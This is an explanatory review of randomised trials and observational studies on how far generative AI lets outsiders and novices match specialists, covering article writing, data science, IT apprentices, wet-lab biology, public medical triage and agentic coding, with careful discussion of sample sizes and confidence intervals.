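The scores in the table don't show how much each group added to the tool's drafts, because none of the published accounts includes a score for the drafts alone. If the drafts would have scored 3.4, the technology specialists added nothing, and the web analysts and marketing specialists added about half a point. If the drafts would have scored 3.8, the technology specialists lowered the score by 0.4 points, and the other groups raised it by only 0.1 or 0.2. In that second case, IG could have improved its technology specialists' articles by telling them not to edit the drafts.

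### What an experiment with 12 specialists can establish

The business press has widely repeated the idea of a wall, but the evidence for it comes from a very small sample. If half of each group had the AI tool, then only six web analysts, 13 marketing specialists and 20 technology specialists wrote articles with it.

A rough calculation shows how little six people can establish. Assume that grades within each group had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is a guess but a reasonable one for a five-point scale. The difference between two groups then has a margin of error of about

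1.96 × 0.7 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. For technology specialists and web analysts, the margin is about 0.64 points, which is larger than the 0.54 points that separated them. For technology and marketing specialists, it is about 0.49, roughly the size of the observed difference of 0.50. The contrast between the two kinds of outsider is therefore somewhat better supported than the contrast between outsiders and insiders, and it is the one that Charter describes as significant.

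The claim that marketing specialists matched the web analysts is weaker still. The two groups were only 0.04 points apart, but the margin of error is about 0.68 points, so the true difference could easily be as large as the one that defines the wall.

Even a bigger sample would not rule out that the groups differed in their interest in writing or in the effort they put into a task outside their job, because researchers can't randomly assign people to occupations. The results fit the idea that knowledge distance matters, and the interviews make that explanation believable. But the trial included only one distant occupation and one kind of article, so it can't show where the wall is in other kinds of work. The word "wall" may also be misleading, because with only two groups of outsiders the researchers could not tell a sudden stop from a gradual decline.

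### Apprentices beyond their curriculum

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports a much larger trial with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools in Germany, where apprenticeship is the main route into skilled work below degree level. The apprentices were training either to develop software or to build and run computer systems. Both occupations have a national curriculum, so the researchers could identify fairly precisely which tasks went beyond it.

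Each IT apprentice did a short baseline task without AI, then one task from the curriculum and two that needed the skills of an early-career software or network engineer. For the two harder tasks, the apprentices count as outsiders from a neighbouring occupation. Half of them could use ChatGPT. The trial's preregistered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), specifies GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 minutes for each task, and a start in October 2025.

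ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 31 percentage points of the maximum on the two tasks beyond their curriculum, and by 44 points on the task they had trained for. Performance roughly doubled across the three tasks. The larger gain on the familiar task fits the idea that AI helps people more when they know the field, but it could also reflect how well each task suited ChatGPT.

Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing. AI did the most to increase the number of serious answers on the tasks that the control group found hardest. Among people who submitted something, those with AI also scored higher.

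The control group had no internet access. Brosch and colleagues chose this because apprentices take their official examinations under the same conditions. The comparison therefore measures what AI adds to the ability employers rely on when they look at a certificate, not what it adds to normal work. Programmers look things up all the time at work, and a control group with a search engine would probably have done better. The control group of consultants at Boston Consulting Group did have a search engine, so the apprentices' gains are not comparable with the consultants' gains.

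The trial also had no expert benchmark. *The Future of Apprenticeships* (Pfeifer, Dörpinghaus and colleagues, November 2024) set out the original plan, which was to find out whether AI could bring apprentices up to the level of highly qualified programmers, and to compare them with a control group that could use the internet. The trial as registered had only two groups, both of apprentices. Vocational teachers reviewed the tasks to confirm their difficulty, but no engineers completed them for comparison.

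It is therefore impossible to calculate what share of the gap the apprentices closed. If a gain of 26 to 31 points roughly doubled their scores, they ended up with about 50 to 60% of the available points. An engineer might have scored 95%, or 60% with 20 minutes and no internet. The researchers call the result "task expansion" because the apprentices got much further with tasks outside their training, but that does not mean they did them as well as the people who normally would.

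Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, mainly because of how well they said they could use AI rather than how well they understood the technology. Their schooling before the apprenticeship made no consistent difference. At IG, the technology specialists wrote the weakest articles, although Candelon and Bojinov describe them as highly capable with AI tools. Skill with AI seems to help people who already know something about the field, but the IG results suggest that it can't replace that knowledge.

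### What people knew afterwards

After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without using AI. Those who had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no worse than the control group, and on several tasks they did better. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning at the end of the experiment, also without AI. Those who had used GPT-4 did no better than those who had not.

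These results are more compatible than they look. The apprentices had to explain something they had been working on a minute earlier. Anyone who had spent 20 minutes stuck without AI or the internet had little to understand, while those with ChatGPT at least had a worked solution in front of them. The consultants answered more general questions, and their control group had spent the same time with tutorials and Stack Overflow, which people can also learn from.

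The consultants' test was also crude. It had only five questions, and on one of them the control group already got 91% right. Participants spent at most three hours on the tasks, and BCG points out that nobody told them about the test beforehand. Even so, consultants who had done the coding task scored no higher on the coding question than those who had not. Both experiments measured knowledge within hours, so neither can show what months of assisted work would do. Trials of longer learning have had mixed results.

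Using GPT-4 did seem to make the consultants more overconfident in it. At the end of the trial, Wiles and colleagues showed all participants seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each. It could not solve four of them, such as choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses or drawing the word "hello" out of keyboard symbols. The control group put its chances on these four at 65 to 75%, which was already far too high, and the consultants who had just used GPT-4 put them 5 to 10 points higher. Those consultants were also clearly more confident about one of the three problems it could solve, so they seem to have come to trust the model more in general rather than become better at telling which tasks suit it.

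This is surprising, because GPT-4 could not do the data-science tasks on its own, and working on them for up to three hours should have taught people something about its limits. Perhaps they could not see its mistakes, or remembered getting much further than they had expected. The training in how to use ChatGPT may also have contributed, since the people who had the tool also had the training. Consultants who were overconfident in GPT-4 before the trial still gained a great deal from it, though perhaps slightly less than the others.

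### Technical and commercial ideas at Procter & Gamble

The trial at Procter & Gamble, which makes consumer goods such as detergent and nappies, involved 776 professionals from technical and commercial departments. They developed ideas for new products with or without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) presents the trial as a study of teamwork, including whether AI can bring together different kinds of expertise.

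Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, and it was harder to tell from a proposal which department its author worked in.

Companies often pair these departments because each overlooks what the other knows, so a tool that helps chemists consider the market, or marketers consider the chemistry, could be valuable. But a balanced proposal can still be wrong. For example, a marketer using AI can suggest a plausible ingredient without knowing whether it would remain stable in the bottle. Participants in the experiment produced ideas rather than finished products, so their work is more like IG's outlines than its articles.

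The convergence could also arise because, as with Noy and Zhang's writers, people who start from similar suggestions by the same model will produce similar work, whether or not they have absorbed another department's expertise. So how much a proposal reveals about its author is not a good measure of whether a marketer can do a chemist's job.

### Comparing distance, task and benchmark

The four trials differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

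| Outsiders and task | Knowledge distance | Compared with | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants doing data science | Moderate: used to business data, but most could barely code | Data scientists without AI | Closed 78%, 63% and 40% of the gap |
| Marketing staff writing web articles | Small | Web analysts with and without AI | Level on outlines, apparently level on articles |
| Technology staff writing web articles | Large | Web analysts with and without AI | Level on outlines, little or no gain on articles |
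| IT apprentices doing engineers' tasks | Small, but a level above their training | Apprentices without AI or internet | Gained 26 to 31 points, no expert benchmark |
| Technical and commercial staff proposing products | Moderate: same company and products | Colleagues from the other department | More balanced proposals |

Only the IG trial deliberately varied knowledge distance while keeping the task the same. The differences by coding experience at Boston Consulting Group provide a second, weaker test. In both, AI nearly made up for missing background when the task was well defined, and background mattered more when people had to decide for themselves what good work would be. The statistical evidence is thin in both cases, but the similar pattern across two such different tasks gives the theory some support.

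The consultants closed most of the gap when writing Python code, which is execution, so the pattern is not simply that AI helps with ideas and fails at execution. An experiment with 128 employees of an industrial company doing knowledge work also contradicts that rule. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) found that AI improved quality when people packaged existing knowledge or created something new, and reduced it when they had to acquire knowledge. On the tasks where quality rose, weaker performers gained the most and results became more alike, while results became more spread out where quality fell.

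It seems to matter more whether someone has already made the specialist's decisions. The consultants worked from written guidelines when they cleaned the data, and IG's outlines followed a template. Outsiders with little background gained least on the prediction task, where they had to choose a method, and on IG's articles, where they had to judge what would appeal to a customer. This explanation is a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing trials after the fact, but a firm could easily test it by giving half of its outsiders a specialist's checklist for the same job.

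Together, the experiments suggest that professionals with AI can do much more of another occupation's work than they could alone, and that they sometimes match its specialists on well-specified parts of the job. But none of the trials followed an outsider through a whole project. Wiles and colleagues say they did not test data science from start to finish or advanced methods such as deep learning. A consultant who can clean a data set with GPT-4 has done one part of a data scientist's job, after someone else has decided that the data needs cleaning.

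### What stronger models might change

The apprentice trial included GPT-5, while the other three took place in 2024 with older models. The result of the Boston Consulting Group coding task is the easiest to update. The task was 90 minutes of routine programming with clear instructions, and non-programmers now give AI agents larger jobs. A current model would very probably do it alone. The consultant's score would then be roughly the model's, and the 14-point gap between consultants and data scientists could disappear or reverse.

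How much a better model would improve IG's articles depends on why the technology specialists did badly. If they mostly pasted in the AI's text, a better model would improve their articles directly and leave them less to improve themselves. It would help only partly if they mostly spoiled good drafts, because they would still cut whatever they did not recognise as useful. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves but do not predict how far.

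Stronger models may or may not make open-ended work like the prediction task easier for outsiders. They should be better at inferring the user's goal, or at asking for clarification, but they can't infer everything from the wording of a task. A specialist may know that a client distrusts a certain kind of forecast, or that last year's data are unreliable, and an outsider may not realise that these things are worth mentioning.

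Specialists would also have the stronger model. At IG, AI raised the scores of the web analysts' outlines by only 0.3 points and the outsiders' by more than one point, so giving everyone the tool narrowed the gap on that task. But the outlines were already scoring above 4 out of 5, so part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect.

Better models might justify some of the consultants' excess confidence, since a current model can play noughts and crosses. The remaining mistakes would be in harder work, where an outsider is less likely to notice them.

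## How far do complete beginners get in biology and medicine?

The consultants and software developers who took on other people's work were already used to similar office tasks. Experiments in biology and medicine have tested people with much less relevant background, such as philosophy students answering questions about viruses, undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and members of the public deciding whether a headache calls for an ambulance. Novices with AI sometimes outscored experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it. People who judged medical scenarios with a chatbot did no better than people who looked things up as they usually would, and did worse in one respect.

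### Written biology tests

In an experiment reported in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and either a choice of 2025 models or ordinary internet search. The novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 and converting back gives

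0.053 × 4.16 = 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 = 18%

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI.

These scores look very low partly because the marking was strict. On several of the tests, people had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and they got no credit for a question if they made a single mistake. Random guessing would get a list of four right one time in 16.

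Experts had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. On practical virology questions, AI raised the novices' score from 5% to 28%, while the experts scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, it raised their score from 10% to 41%, while the experts scored 31%. AI closed 132% of the gap between unaided novices and experts on the virology test and 150% on the pathogen test. The experts still did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

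The comparison put the experts at a disadvantage. They had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not use a model or ask a colleague. It is unclear how much they would have gained from more time. The novices without AI barely improved as the hours passed, but an expert can probably do more with an extra hour than someone who doesn't understand the question. An expert with the same models might have scored far higher, but nobody tested that. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a novice with AI and plenty of time can beat an expert who has neither.

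The comparison with experts also comes from only ten of the 57 participants. Those ten took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had a technical background, did the coding and other long tasks, typically one each. Some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

### Why did novices score below the model?

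In molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research knowledge, models alone scored 61% and novices using models scored 42%.

About 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if a person rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, and someone who knows no biology has little basis for telling them apart. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

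Novices with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on less structured problems. Another possible explanation is that the novices had better information than the model answering alone. They could use a research tool with internet access. A few also found questions from this test posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

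Novices did no better with AI on one long virology problem. They scored 0.534 out of 1 with it and 0.582 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they made AI less useful by giving both groups the key scientific paper, so novices only had to read it, not find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI can't help with long problems, but it suggests that some of AI's value on other tasks came from finding the right source.

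### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written test can't show whether someone can carry out laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practising or watching others and can't fully put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner who reads the baker's description may still get it wrong. Laboratory examples include keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which trainees usually learn from a supervisor working beside them.

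*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026), tested whether a chatbot could make up for the lack of a supervisor. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what result to produce but got no instructions for producing it. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half could not use AI. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

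All the participants were novices at laboratory work, but half came from biological subjects. They probably knew far more biology than the people who took the written tests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

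Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But participants had some choice over attendance. If AI affected who kept attending, random assignment no longer fully protects this comparison from bias.

### How much can nine successes tell us?

There were only nine successes in total, and one more in the group with AI would have made the two groups practically equal. The confidence interval on the main result is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

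The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI is no help in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a five- or tenfold improvement on a typical task look very unlikely for the AI models of mid-2025.

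More people with AI also got through the intermediate steps. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps within a task follow one another, so anyone who gets far into a task is counted at every step along the way. That makes the 21 leads closer to a few separate pieces of evidence. They still fit the idea that AI helps people start an unfamiliar task and get further into it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls completing all the core tasks the trial's most demanding measure, and that measure may have been too demanding to show partial help.

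As in the trial with IT apprentices, no experts did the tasks for comparison, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap the novices closed.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

Several findings suggest that written advice was not what the novices lacked most. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

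More than half of the novices managed cell culture without AI or a teacher, even though it is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. The novices struggled much more with a DNA task that began with planning on a computer, which depends less on manual skill and observation.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for this task. They found that many participants had started the lab work with a plan that could not succeed. Hands-on work had seemed to be the main obstacle because, by the original count, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the right materials and only 12 of them went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

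| Successes among people with AI | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who had requested the right materials | 12 / 56 | 21% |
| Who had a workable plan in their last attempt | 12 / 29 | 41% |

The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, the models often gave incorrect advice on a part of the task that a computer should be good at. The group without AI requested the right materials about as often, so the bad advice doesn't seem to have left people worse off than searching the web would have, but it helps explain why they were not better off.

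Both explanations are probably partly right. A trained biologist would have caught some of the bad plans before starting, so the novices lacked knowledge as well as manual skill.

### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came out. The table shows the median predictions for completing the three core tasks.

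| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, even about novices without AI. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, or assumed more guidance than the participants got. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could also be chance.

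The forecasters as a whole expected AI to more than double the success rate. Many people had drawn similar conclusions from written tests. In an essay for METR, one of the trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A model that answers such questions well can still fail to get a novice through the work, because the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong before asking about it.

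After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low. They predate the finding that wrong advice caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found. The older models were also much worse at answering badly written questions, which novices often write.

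### Newer models, but no newer trial

No one seems to have repeated either biology experiment with the models of late 2026. Repeats are rare because such experiments can be slow and expensive. According to the METR essay, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running.

Tests of models working alone on laboratory problems suggest that their advice has improved but is not yet reliable. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to adapt published procedures to new experiments, as scientists had done in real projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34% and 47%.

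*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real research projects and asked them what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible idea. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

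An experienced biologist might supply the missing sentence without thinking, while a beginner would not know that anything was missing. If so, the same model would be more useful to the biologist. This is a guess, since Reilly and colleagues did not test people.

Trained scientists use AI a lot, but they too say it helps them less in the laboratory than at their desks. This finding comes from a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall described in September 2026 in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

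### Medical decisions at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines a decision nearly everyone faces at some point, whether to see a doctor. In the study, 1,298 adults in Britain read descriptions of medical problems as if they were the patient. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, working separately, had listed the relevant conditions.

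The experiment ran between August and October 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as people using a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This means the control group named one no more than about 48% of the time, around half the rate of the models alone.

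AI did not close the gap here, and people would have been better at naming conditions without it. The models themselves easily recognised a possible illness from a written description, but they chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten, so even someone who followed their advice perfectly would often have made the wrong decision.

The models had an advantage in these comparisons. They received a complete, orderly description, which no real patient has. An answer also counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither point explains why the control group did better than people with a chatbot, since both groups read the same scenarios and were marked the same way.

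### Where the conversations failed

The transcripts show at what stage the right answer got lost.

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a person about it | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The person gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which details matter.

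The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came when people gave their answers. About a third of the time, they left out a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation. A model mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who ran the study, said that the AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

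Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tests its medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the difficulty real people have in using it.

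### Medical students got much more from AI

Medical students diagnosed written cases far more accurately with AI in a small randomised trial published in March 2026, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Among the 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease, 85.3% of students with AI were correct, compared with none of those without it.

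These students were typically in their eighth semester, so they were far from complete beginners. They could summarise a case and knew what the suggested diseases were, which could explain why they did so much better with AI than the public did in Britain. That would fit the idea that knowledge distance matters. But the two trials used different cases and marking. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people could often look up for themselves, whereas the students faced diseases they had little hope of identifying unaided. Some of the difference in results must come from that, and nobody has given both groups the same cases.

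### Can a better chatbot interview the patient?

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot can ask for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own real symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. In the basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation. The other four asked questions or kept the conversation going before settling on a diagnosis, and they were on average 27.6% more accurate.

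The chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. A list counted as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a health professional. The doctors could not ask questions or examine anyone, as they would in an appointment, so the trial is better evidence that structured questions help than that chatbots diagnose better than doctors.

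Asking better questions only improves the information the model receives. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' diagnoses but not what people did with them, and a person with an excellent list of five possible illnesses may still not know whether to go to hospital. In the British study, more of the right answers were lost after the model had mentioned them than before.

More recent trials of AI help around doctor's appointments have had mixed results. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), published in October, compared a plain chatbot with agents designed to prepare people for an appointment, among users of the Google Health App. People who used the agents were more likely than chatbot users to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

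In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients randomly assigned access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care overall, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The researchers could not tell whether that was good or bad for the patients' health. Someone who ignores a doctor may avoid an unnecessary treatment or miss one they need.

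A trial in China may provide the direct comparison of ordinary people, models and doctors. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. According to its registry entry, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but no results seem to be public yet. In Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting participants to compare an ordinary chatbot with a structured interface meant to fix both incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor use of the advice.

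## Does expertise still matter when an AI agent does the work?

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. An AI agent does most of that work too. Someone who wants a booking page for a clinic can describe it in two sentences to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads the existing files, writes new ones, runs the program and corrects the errors it finds. The person still decides what to ask for and whether the result is good enough, but may never look at the code.

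Using an agent could make a beginner's ignorance matter less, because the agent can program, or more, because it does a lot of work before anyone looks at the result. Most of the evidence comes from software, where people have used agents the most.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

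A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. Each instruction set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. That number rose to 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. By this standard, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong.

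An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to five. Much of that difference seems to come from the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Compounded over the four steps from novice to expert, that would be about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

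Success also rose with expertise. "Verified success" means the model classified the person as having achieved their goal and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the person's explicit confirmation. The rates in the table are adjusted to compare similar work.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
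| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned with no code written, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

When a session had a problem, such as an error or a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Across all their sessions, experts reached verified success 33% of the time, but many of the rest probably also went well without leaving hard evidence.

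Most of the benefit of expertise comes by the intermediate level. If the intermediate rate is 28% and the expert rate is 33%, intermediates are 13 points above novices, which is about 72% of the 18-point gap between novices and experts.

### Is it enough to understand the problem?

Occupation made much less difference than rated expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure of at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

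The two results suggest that a coding background matters little and that understanding the problem matters more. The accountant is not a programmer but knows the accounting that the script requires, and Claude can supply the programming. A marketer who asked for the same script would lack the accounting knowledge as well, and the 29% figure is not evidence that the marketer would do equally well. The consultants and technology specialists in the earlier trials were closer to the marketer's position, because they lacked knowledge of the task's subject.

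Success in this study also depends on what each person set out to do. A novice who wants a simple web page and gets it succeeds, as does an engineer who rebuilds a payment system. Adjusting for task value partly accounts for these differences, but similar success rates don't show that people outside software and software workers produce equally good software.

Occupation is also a poor measure of coding skill. The model inferred occupation from clues in about 70% of sessions, and a biologist may have been programming for years. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured skill directly. They tested 100 students in computer science, writing and general reasoning, and had them build small web applications by instructing Claude Sonnet 4. "Vibe coding" is the popular name for building software this way without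 reading the code, and the students could not see any of it. A person graded the applications without knowing who had made them.

Computer-science scores correlated with application quality at 0.39, and writing scores at 0.29. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in quality that each score could account for, about 15% and 8%. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation for writing was no longer significant.

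So knowing how programs work seems to help even people who can't see the program. Perhaps they have learned to break a request into parts or to guess which cases will go wrong. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, so the study can't show how far behind someone with no training would fall.

### How much of the expertise effect is real?

The same model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could create part of the link between them. If a person's instructions don't work, a model that has read the whole transcript may rate that person as a novice because of the outcome. The definitions also overlap. Asking Claude to verify its work can raise a person's expertise rating, and if the tests pass, a success can become a verified success. The looser measure of partial success avoids some of this overlap and still shows a gap of about 14 points,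 but the same model judged that too. Rating expertise from the opening instruction alone would be a cleaner test.

Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records of activity. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but such records can't confirm that someone is an expert.

The data are also observational, so experts may differ from novices in other ways, such as patience or how much they have used the tool. The company could not see what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code. It also left out automated uses of Claude Code, where people may steer much less.

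Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people outside software believe they can use it. It has published the exact wording of its classifiers, so outsiders could try them on public collections of agent sessions, but the transcripts behind these results are private. The broad finding that people who know what they want do better is easy to believe, but the precise figures are less certain, especially those behind the claim that deep expertise adds little beyond a working knowledge.

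### METR's trials of experienced developers

Experts can also misjudge whether AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in several large projects, using the coding tool Cursor. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists some possible reasons, including that the developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's code and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up.

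This result is now out of date, because the tools were much weaker then and the developers mostly worked alongside them rather than handing over whole tasks. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

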